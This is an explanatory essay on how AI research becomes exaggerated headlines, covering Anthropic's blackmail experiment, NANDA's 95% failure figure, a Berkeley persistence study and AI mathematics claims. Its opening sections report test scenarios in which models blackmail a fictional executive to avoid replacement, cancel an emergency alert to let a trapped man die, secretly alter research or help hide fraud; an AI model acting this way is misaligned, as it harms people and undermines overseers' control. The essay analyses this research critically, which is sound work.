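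Critics objected that Anthropic had written the scenario like a thriller and then acted shocked when the model resorted to blackmail. The scenario included an affair, a deadline and only one form of leverage, and a model trained on huge amounts of fiction has learned from many examples of how such plots continue.

A year later, Anthropic's own researchers gave this objection some support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had hardly covered the use of tools such as email. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. Training a model on invented stories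 about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, although the researchers hadn't written the stories to be about blackmail.

This explains the behaviour but doesn't make it harmless. If a program has access to a company's email and sends a threat because that is what happens in thrillers, the recipient still gets the threat.

Car makers drive cars into walls to learn what happens to the passengers. These tests are useful even though engineers stage them, but they don't measure how often real journeys end in a crash. AI safety testers work in a similar way. If a model does something terrible once in a million conversations, they could wait a very long time to see it, so they set up a situation that provokes it. The rate they measure applies only to that situation, a limit that "Will Likely Blackmail You" omits.

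Salib defends the experiment on two further grounds. Researchers in an earlier study had told models to pursue their goal at all costs, but in some versions of this one, models were given no explicit goal and still misbehaved at high rates. Models also blackmailed less often when they had written that they suspected a test, whereas one would expect them to do it more often if they were just playing along. (The researchers couldn't assign suspicion at random, so runs with and without it may differ in other ways.) Salib accepts that nobody should expect 96% of future email assistants to blackmail their managers, but also argues that scenarios like this one "arise frequently" in the real world. That seems too strong, because although companies often replace software, the software rarely has access to emails revealing an affair and no other way to avoid being replaced.

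Models have changed since 2025. Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% of runs. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well. A model can do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later models did.

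The original team has also looked for failures in newer models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe models from several companies that secretly altered a research project or helped a user hide fraud. They stress that these are not real incidents, and that they adjusted the invented scenarios until they found failures. The failure rates they report therefore don't show which company's model is safest, or how often such failures happen in real workplaces.

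### A flop that reached 10 million views

The word "blackmail" describes software in terms of a human crime. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the YouTuber Drew Spartz told an audience of video makers in Berkeley, California, in 2026 that he had made a video about Anthropic's experiment for his channel, Species, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found buried in the research paper. The video went on to get 10 million views.

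The detail comes from the most extreme scenario of the June study, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic call for help has to pass through the AI, which can cancel alerts. Salib reports that the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average, with Claude Opus 4 at 65% and DeepSeek-R1 at 94%. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Nolan noted in June that Anthropic's researchers called this set-up "extremely contrived" and didn't think anyone would use a current model this way.

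Within the story, "murder" is a reasonable word for what the models did. Someone who cancels a call for help so that a trapped man will die could well face that charge, and Salib, who teaches law, uses "murder" and "homicide" throughout. Lynch and colleagues also use the word, describing their earlier work as "scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage, and murder". Spartz's title had room for the word "scenarios", which would have told people that nobody had died.

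The detail must have been fairly easy to find, because Fox 5 NY included it in the headline *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* when the study was new.

The reference list for a video that is probably Spartz's still has the video's earlier title, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. The earlier title was also wrong, since the models threatened no researcher. The list cites a Newsweek story, not the paper, for the statement that an AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee". A blogger transcribed the narration in *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), so anyone can compare it with what the researchers wrote.

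Much of the video is accurate. The narrator explains that researchers had set up an experiment, gives rates that match the study's, and mentions that an explicit instruction not to exploit people's private affairs cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. But he never tells viewers that Kyle is fictional, and he leaves out the researchers' remark about how contrived the lethal test was.

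Some of the rest is wrong or unsupported. In the opening lines, he says the researchers "didn't even hint at it", right after a sentence credited in the source list to Fortune's story about the May test. In that test, the researchers had told the model to consider its long-term goals and left it one way to survive. He lists "Claude Sonnet" among the "most murderous" models without a version number, although one version of Claude Sonnet was the only model that never cancelled the alert. He also says that "the godfathers of AI" have endorsed the results. The source list has no reference for this, and its clips of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are dated 2024, before the experiment.

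Spartz's story doesn't prove that the new title caused the 10 million views. He compared one video before and after the change, and other things may have changed in the same weeks. YouTube's software may have begun to recommend the video, or bigger channels may have passed it on. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, for instance, a streamer plays the same narration to his own audience. The story is still good evidence of an incentive, because Spartz believes the word "murder" brought the views and was recommending the method to other video makers.

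### How editors test a headline

To measure a headline's effect, an editor has to show different versions to similar people at the same time. The editor or a colleague writes several headlines for one article, and software shows each visitor one of them at random. The software counts how often each version is shown (its impressions) and how often it is clicked, then divides clicks by impressions to get the click-through rate. Once enough people have seen every version, the editor chooses the one with the highest rate, and the site shows it to everybody. Because the headlines are assigned at random, the groups should differ only in which headline they saw, so a difference in click-through rate too large to be luck comes from the wording.

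The American site Upworthy, which became famous for click-bait in the early 2010s, ran such a test for every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) made 32,487 of these experiments public. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the most promising few went into the test. For a story about a little girl's reaction to some cartoons, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, while one that called her answer "Incredibly Troubling" had 0.66%.

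Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to test whether negative words bring in readers. They began with 22,743 tests from January 2013 to April 2015 and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines. These tests included 53,699 headlines, with over 205 million impressions and nearly 2.8 million clicks. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard word list (the most common negative ones were "wrong", "bad" and "awful") and compared headlines for the same story, allowing for length and difficulty. They registered their predictions before they got the data, so they couldn't pick a prediction to fit the result.

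In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%. This was true even though Upworthy advertised itself as a source of positive news.

Sad words raised the click-through rate slightly, angry words had no clear effect, and fearful words lowered it, which was the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. So the study doesn't show that frightening people brings clicks.

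### What 2.3% is worth

The 2.3% is a relative change, and it is easy to misread as 2.3 people in every hundred. The average click-through rate in the tests was 1.39%. Suppose that a site shows a headline a million times:

- At 1.39%, it gets 13,900 clicks.
- With one more negative word, the rate rises to 1.39% × 1.023, or about 1.42%. That makes about 14,220 clicks, a gain of 320.
- With one more positive word instead, it gets about 13,760 clicks, a loss of roughly 140.

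At the $10 per thousand page views assumed earlier for a news outlet, 320 extra clicks bring in $3.20. A publisher that makes the same choice on a thousand articles, each with a million impressions, gets 320,000 more clicks and $3,200, a small sum for a site of that size. Picking the best of several complete headlines matters much more. The two versions of the cartoon story differ by 4,400 clicks per million impressions, even though both contain a negative word.

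The Upworthy research can't explain what happened to Spartz's video either. An increase of 2.3% is too small to turn a flop into a hit. "Blackmail" and "murder" are also both negative words, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the number of negative words. If the new title did cause the jump, it worked through something Robertson and colleagues didn't measure, perhaps that murder is a bigger story.

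### Trouble in the archive

In 2023 another scholar told the archive's creators that some tests had shown one headline suspiciously more often than another. Matias (2024) describes the investigation. The likely cause was a cache, a temporary copy of the page that helped the site handle heavy traffic. The cache had probably stored the page with one headline and shown that version to everyone until the copy expired, then done the same with the next, so the headline visitors saw would have depended on when they came. If one version ran in the evening and another at four in the morning, part of the difference in clicks might come from different people being online at those hours.

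The problem affected tests between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. In their formal correction to the archive paper, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that it affected up to 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. They warned seven research teams, who reran their analyses without the doubtful tests. Robertson's team got nearly identical results.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success*, by a second group, analysed 24,333 pairs of comparable headlines from the same archive. It also found that negative emotion words raised click-through rates, as did longer headlines and pronouns such as "I" and "they", while "we" lowered them. This result survived the correction too. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one team's method, but both teams used data from visitors to a single click-bait site, collected more than ten years ago. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over the course of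 those years, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that the style worked best while it was new.

Newer research has turned to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* has its main finding in its title. Sharing differs from clicking because friends and colleagues can see it. Robertson and colleagues think this may be why fear and anger seem to help stories spread in other studies but didn't attract clicks in theirs. An alarming AI headline might therefore gain more from being shared than from being clicked.

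The archive contains only totals for each headline, so nobody can tell whether a person who clicked read to the end, believed the story or felt cheated by it. Robertson and colleagues warn against concluding that readers who chose negative headlines felt worse. The tests recorded even less about people who didn't click. The average click rate was 1.39%, so more than 98 times out of 100, people saw a headline and didn't open the article, and whatever they learned about the story came from the headline alone.

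## Two studies that became headlines about AI failure and harm

Many people who heard in August 2025 that 95% of companies' AI projects fail also read only the headline. The figure comes from a report by NANDA, a project of the MIT Media Lab. The report wasn't publicly available when Fortune's story about it went viral, according to Wiblin, who made a video about the report for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Readers who followed the link reached a form that asked for their personal details and their plans for using the "agentic web".

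### What the 95% counted

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) draws on 52 interviews, a survey of another 153 people and a review of 300 publicly known AI projects. The famous number concerns only tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task, such as analysing contracts. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one in a small trial, and 5% had put one into regular use. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives described it as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". NANDA didn't define "marked" or "sustained".

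Out of 100 such organisations, 80 never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, five succeeded, so the failure rate among those that tried was 75%. The 95% figure also counts the 80 that never tried. Wiblin compares this to announcing that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date. NANDA did divide by the number of pilots for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which gave a success rate of about 83%, but it didn't do this for the custom tools.

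Reporters repeated an error that NANDA had already made. Its report applies the 95% figure to organisations "getting zero return", to "integrated AI pilots" and to "enterprise AI solutions", as if these were the same thing. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) told readers that 95% of organisations were seeing no business return. That summary was faithful to the report, but the data don't support the claim. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and still couldn't work out where the 95% came from. According to Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), he wanted NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

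The 25% figure is better, but it is also unreliable. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations, and only about ten ran a pilot. Three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%, even assuming a random sample, and NANDA disclosed little about how it chose its interviewees. NANDA calls the report's figures "directionally accurate". Wiblin lists most of these problems, but then proposes as the proper headline that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". This makes the same mistake in the optimistic direction, because a tool could count as a success if a manager said it had made staff more productive.

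The 95% figure also excludes the AI tools that most employees were using. Nearly 40% of the organisations had deployed general tools like ChatGPT or Copilot, and at more than 90% of the companies, workers regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. NANDA gave these tools little credit because they mainly improve "individual productivity, not P&L performance", even though a productivity gain alone was enough for a custom tool to count as a success.

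Fortune then reported a different test of success and a larger sample. In the article that made the report famous, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". A tool that halved a department's paperwork would pass NANDA's test but not this one. Estrada also gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, more than double the numbers in the report. Three days later, Kahn (2025) repeated the larger numbers in another Fortune article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. Wiblin complains that Fortune never corrected them.

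### A remedy from the people who make it

NANDA ("Networked Agents and Decentralized AI") is a project that designs protocols, or shared technical rules, for an internet full of AI agents. Its report concludes that companies' AI tools fail mainly because they don't remember or learn, and that agentic AI "directly addresses the learning gap". It names NANDA as one of the best ways forward. According to Wiblin, two of the report's four authors work on agent frameworks at MIT, another is a product manager for agents at Microsoft, and the fourth founded a start-up that sells agent systems. The report notes that its views are not those of the authors' employers, but it does not disclose the authors' interest in the technology they recommend.

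That interest is a reason to check how they got from the data to the remedy. They had asked people to rate the obstacles to expanding a pilot from 1 to 10. Unwillingness to adopt new tools rated highest, followed by doubts about the quality of the models. The tools' failure to learn may still be the underlying problem. A lawyer in the study avoided AI for important contracts because it kept repeating the same mistakes, and others may have resisted new tools for similar reasons. But a survey in which people rated reluctance to adopt tools as the biggest obstacle is weak support for buying agents.

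Kahn did tell Fortune's readers that NANDA might have an incentive to conclude that current AI falls short, but said there was no sign it had skewed its results. The report's critics have interests too. Raynovich runs Futuriom, an analyst firm that is building a database of successful corporate AI projects, and admits that this biases its data. He argues that 95% of companies can't be failing because the database already has more than 130 cases with clear benefits. That's a poor argument, because if 2,600 companies had tried AI and 95% had failed, there would still be 130 successes.

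### Falling shares and later surveys

Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies linked to AI fell in the week of Fortune's story. According to a photo caption in Kahn's article, the study drove many tech shares "sharply lower". Kahn is more careful in the article itself, where he calls the report part of the "supposed rationale" for the sell-off, along with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI start-ups. He thinks investors were looking for an excuse to sell and read only the headlines.

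Earlier surveys support that view. The consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and Kahn notes that such results had no effect on the stock market. Financial reporters have to explain a fall in prices on the day it happens, and a frightening number from MIT was available. Prices alone can't show why people sold. Linking the fall to the report still made a study with 52 interviews look more important and gave reporters a bigger story.

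A much larger survey from 2026 shows how far the answer depends on the test. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) is based on 1,719 people in 97 countries, who answered in May and June:

- 80% reported that AI had improved their own productivity.
- 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier.
- About 6% attributed 5% or more of that profit to AI and also called its value "significant".

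A journalist could turn the last figure into "94% of companies fail to get real value from AI" and the first into "AI makes four in five workers more productive". Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, has a similar gap, with 81% reporting faster decisions and work but only 25% deeply transforming their business. McKinsey and Deloitte both sell advice to companies that want more from AI, so they benefit from finding that AI is widely used but profits are disappointing. The respondents are also judging their own employers' projects. Still, the surveys are consistent with the most defensible part of NANDA's report, that people find AI useful long before it affects their company's financial results.

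### Ten minutes with a chatbot

On 9 October 2026, the University of California, Berkeley issued a press release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". It called the research a "landmark study". Unlike NANDA's report, the paper behind it presents a proper experiment, and anyone can read it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a chat assistant that had access to each problem and would give the answer if asked. The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

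The second experiment repeated this with 667 people. The researchers also gave the control group a panel of tips and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost something. The third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Of its 201 participants, 168 passed the checks and counted in the results.

Cramer (2026) reports in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* that, in the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved about 20% fewer of the last problems than the control group and skipped twice as many. In the reading experiment, those who had lost the assistant got 76% of the last questions right, against 89% for the control group. That gap was 0.42 times the typical spread between individuals (a measure called Cohen's d), which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect.

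The researchers measured persistence by how often people skipped questions. In the reading test, the AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%, or about 20 questions against two or three, a difference that a handful of people could produce. When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its rate dropped to 6%, but the gap was still larger than chance would easily explain. In the second experiment, which was the largest, the AI group again skipped more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three practice problems, the AI group skipped 7% and the control group 5%.

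| Phrase in the headline | What the researchers did or found |
|---|---|
| "Using AI" | The assistant gave complete answers on request. People who asked only for hints or explanations did about as well as the control group. |
| "for just 10 minutes" | Roughly how long people had the assistant. |
| "erodes" | The test followed at once. Whether the effect lasts for hours or days is unknown. |
| "your ability" | Skipping cost nothing, so a skipped question may show a lack of interest rather than of ability. |
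| "to persist" | The measure was the share of three questions that people skipped, with no clear difference in the largest experiment. |
| "at hard things" | Fraction problems such as ¾ ÷ ½, or short reading questions with four possible answers. |

The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticized the release on Bluesky on 11 October. He compared the study to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. Cutts (2026) reports the comparison in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* and agrees that the finding is much less dramatic than the headline. People who have just lost a shovel may well dig badly for a while, but that wouldn't show that using the shovel had harmed them.

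A related objection is that the control group had simply had more practice, and the paper's appendix gives this some support. By the time of the test, people in that group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves. One of the three test problems, (⅔ + ¼) × ⅗, repeated an earlier one. But practice may not explain everything. In the second experiment, people who asked the assistant for answers did worse on the test than they had before they got the assistant, which looks more like getting worse than missing a chance to improve. These people had chosen to use it that way, though, so they may have been less keen on fractions to begin with.

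### Who wrote "erodes"

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, replied to Bergstrom that the idea of ten minutes of AI eroding people's thinking was "really misrepresenting our study", and that the researchers weren't to blame for strange articles in the press. Bergstrom disagreed "vehemently". He argued that scientists can't rewrite a New York Times story, but they can check a university press office's release and have a duty to do so.

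Cutts, a science journalist, mostly sides with Bergstrom on this point. She says press releases look like news stories but are ads that institutions write to attract the media's attention. Scientists have considerable control over these releases but almost none over what newspapers, podcasters or YouTubers do next. She holds scientists partly responsible for bad releases, but thinks they have little influence over science news as a whole.

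The paper makes Dubey's position harder to defend. In the version of 3 October, six days before the release, Liu and colleagues write that no earlier work had examined "how AI use erodes cognitive processes and undermines autonomous thought", and that theirs fills this gap. Their conclusion refers to "measurable erosion" after brief use and warns that the effects of years of daily use could be "profound and difficult to reverse". The headline's strongest verb also appears in the paper. Liu and colleagues do list the study's limits clearly, including that they tested people immediately and only once.

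Liu and colleagues posted the paper in April, and The Decoder used "erode" in a headline before Berkeley's press office did. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* at least specified how people used AI, a limit that Berkeley's headline left out. Cramer's article for Fast Company, dated 11 May, referred to impaired "brain performance", although the study took no brain measurements. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, reprinted it. Dubey had also given reporters strong material. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* quotes his warning of a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of". That is a prediction about years of schooling, but the reading experiment took about 13 minutes.

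### How exaggeration gets from releases into the news

Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) measured this step for health research in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, published in the medical journal BMJ. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They checked each release and story for three kinds of claim that went further than the paper.

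| Exaggeration | Share of releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If 33 of 100 news stories about correlations follow an exaggerated press release, about 27 of those 33 (81%) will exaggerate, as will 12 of the other 67. The press office will therefore have exaggerated first in 27 of the 39 exaggerated stories, or about seven in ten. This means the popular picture of careful scientists and reckless journalists is mostly wrong, though reporters are still responsible for adding the exaggeration in the other 12.

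The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who likes bold claims may make them to both the press office and reporters, in which case a sober release wouldn't have helped much. Sumner and colleagues also judged accuracy against the original paper, so a release that repeats a paper's own overstatement counts as accurate. By that standard, "erodes" and NANDA's "zero return" would probably both count as accurate.

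A later trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), tested how editing press releases affects the news. Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues worked with nine British press offices on 312 releases. They randomly chose which releases to edit before publication, either by matching the claims to the strength of the evidence or by adding a sentence on whether the study could show a cause. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to correct the release's claims, and in 52% when they hadn't.

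That is a small gain, partly because press offices didn't always accept the edits and some of the unedited releases were careful anyway. When the researchers compared releases by what they contained, the difference was much larger, 60% against 32%. But this comparison was no longer randomized, and careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways.

Careful releases didn't lose coverage. About 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had assigned them more cautious claims, and the 2014 study had found little evidence that exaggeration brought more coverage. Lewis Bott and colleagues (2019) studied readers instead, and stated their result in the paper's title, *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest*. At least in health research, the evidence suggests that press officers don't have to exaggerate to get noticed,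 though they may believe they do. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on AI research, where reporters may be quicker to pick up a dramatic claim.

### Wanting it to be true

The Berkeley headline "absolutely delighted" Cutts, who recognized the feeling as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's beliefs and look harder for faults in evidence against them. Many people who doubt that AI is as useful as its makers claim, or who worry that it makes students lazy, must have felt something similar when they read that AI was a failing product, in the 95% report, or a harmful one, in the Berkeley release.

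In *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) tested how this affects checking. They had students test their own saliva for an invented enzyme condition, using a strip of paper that never changed colour. They told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the condition. The second group took longer to accept that the test had finished, and more of them repeated it. The students didn't have to lie or be foolish to stop checking good news sooner.

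Something similar seems to have happened to the 95% figure. A reader who thought AI was overrated had little reason to fill in NANDA's form and ask for the report. Several of those who examined the report critically were annoyed by it, like Raynovich with his database of successes. Late in 2025, the newsletter Exponential View tried to trace the figure to its origin and contacted the authors and MIT. Its verdict, reproduced in beSpacific's *How “95%” escaped into the world and why so many believed it*, was "not reliable". By then the figure had appeared in the Financial Times and The Economist.

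Enthusiasts behave the same way. In October 2025, Wharton reported that 75% of companies were already getting a positive return from generative AI. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, describes people sharing the report with as much satisfaction as others had shown when sharing the 95% figure ten weeks earlier. Enthusiasts will welcome company announcements of success, the subject of the next section, just as readily.

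People can question a headline even when it suits their views. Bergstrom has spent years criticizing exaggerated claims about AI and co-wrote an online course on whether chatbots are "bullshit machines". A study showing that chatbots weaken people's persistence would have suited him well, but he still criticized the headline two days after it appeared.

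## Announcements of mathematical breakthroughs in 2025 and 2026

In mid-October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. He added that all of them had been open for decades. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the English mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the problems have become "a series of PR coups" for the biggest technology companies.

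GPT-5 had not solved any of the ten. It had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved them.

### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew over a few posts on X. The first post made a modest claim about a problem that somebody had solved 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", as they were on Bloom's website. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". The verb "found" made the change easier because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. This claim became unrecognizable on X alone, whereas the "Your Brain on ChatGPT" story did so after passing through reporters and headline writers.

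Bloom replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", explaining that "open" on the website only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". The Decoder, which softened his phrase to "a dramatic misinterpretation", reported that he objected right away and that most of the original posts soon disappeared. By Sunday 19 October, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) had reported the claim and Bloom's answer together on TechCrunch. People who had missed the posts on X therefore learned of both at once, which hadn't happened with the drone story.

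Bloom was unusually well placed to stop the claim because it depended on what a word meant on his own website. OpenAI's competitors also helped. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Their criticism was correct, though both had an obvious interest in OpenAI looking foolish.

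Some critics then overstated the case against the model. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote in Bloomberg that it had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references to other people's papers. OpenAI employees, not the model, presented the answers as new.

The search itself was useful. An answer to one of Erdős's questions may be in a paper about something else that uses different terminology, so a keyword search won't find it. Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone and had missed ten answers. If they had stayed unnoticed, somebody could have spent months proving results that were already published. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thought at the time that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was saving people this kind of tedious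 work.

That assessment was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published the following September, notes that some of the first open problems AI solved were Erdős problems, this time with new proofs. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, was launching a test of 68 problems that Bloom had chosen at its request and that were still open in August 2026.

### An employee's joke and a company's failure

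In July 2026 another employee of an AI company, the Anthropic number theorist Levent Alpöge, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was "false". The conjecture is a famous 1939 claim about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Alpöge thanked a friend for asking about it and "other close friend Fable", a version of Anthropic's model Claude, for "working during the World Cup final".

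Alpöge's announcement looked less serious than Weil's, but he had attached the mathematics. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. The exaggeration was small and came from Fortune, whose headline called the 87-year-old problem "century-old".

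Three weeks later Anthropic announced that Claude, at a staff member's request, had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and carries a million-dollar prize. The hypothesis says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude did raise the proven minimum for the share of these zeros that are on the line. Raising that minimum does not prove the hypothesis, because a single zero off the line would make it false.

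Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* distinguished the two and added that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. This was a fair description of Anthropic's August paper, but anyone who remembered it as a verdict on what AI could do would have been surprised in November.

### 722 manuscripts, three of them withdrawn

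On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts online, all written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Engadget also reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

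"Hundreds" means little without the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is low, but mathematicians had been unable to answer these questions.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. Retraction Watch covers retractions, so it made the withdrawals its headline in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A reader who remembered Weil's post could easily have thought the same thing had happened again.

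Within a day, people had found a fatal error in three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but the error rate could be higher because that figure counts only what had been found by then. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing the proofs in some. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it wasn't surprising for one error to invalidate three papers, and that he expected people to find more. On the first day, OpenAI had warned that the results no computer had checked might contain errors. Chen (2026) put the warning in the headline, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

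Outside mathematicians could see that AI had improved at mathematics even if some of the manuscripts were wrong. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026) reports that colleagues' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, but says that AI has clearly become "remarkably good at proving theorems". The article also criticizes AI enthusiasts for wanting to move too fast, which makes this assessment more persuasive than the same words from OpenAI.

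### What "checked in Lean" means

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean rejects a proof if one step doesn't follow from the others, no matter who wrote the proof or why.

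Proof-checking software can't confirm that the theorem it has checked is the one in the headline. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. The blog's two-line Lean version looks right but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept the proof, and readers will credit the author with a theorem that hasn't been proved.

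About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers and never said that it covered every main result, but a journalist who wrote that a computer had checked 45% of the manuscripts would have been wrong.

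### Seventeen million lines

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note that began "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

Readers had good reason to be careful at first. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Anthropic also stood to gain. The day before, its executives had celebrated the company's stock-market listing at Nasdaq in New York, and the Associated Press illustrated *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) with a photograph of them there.

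The checks took hours. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC. At 17:18, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reported that no independent mathematician had publicly verified the proof, which was a reasonable statement at the time. A separately written checking program accepted the whole proof at 19:05, and a second did so at 21:19.

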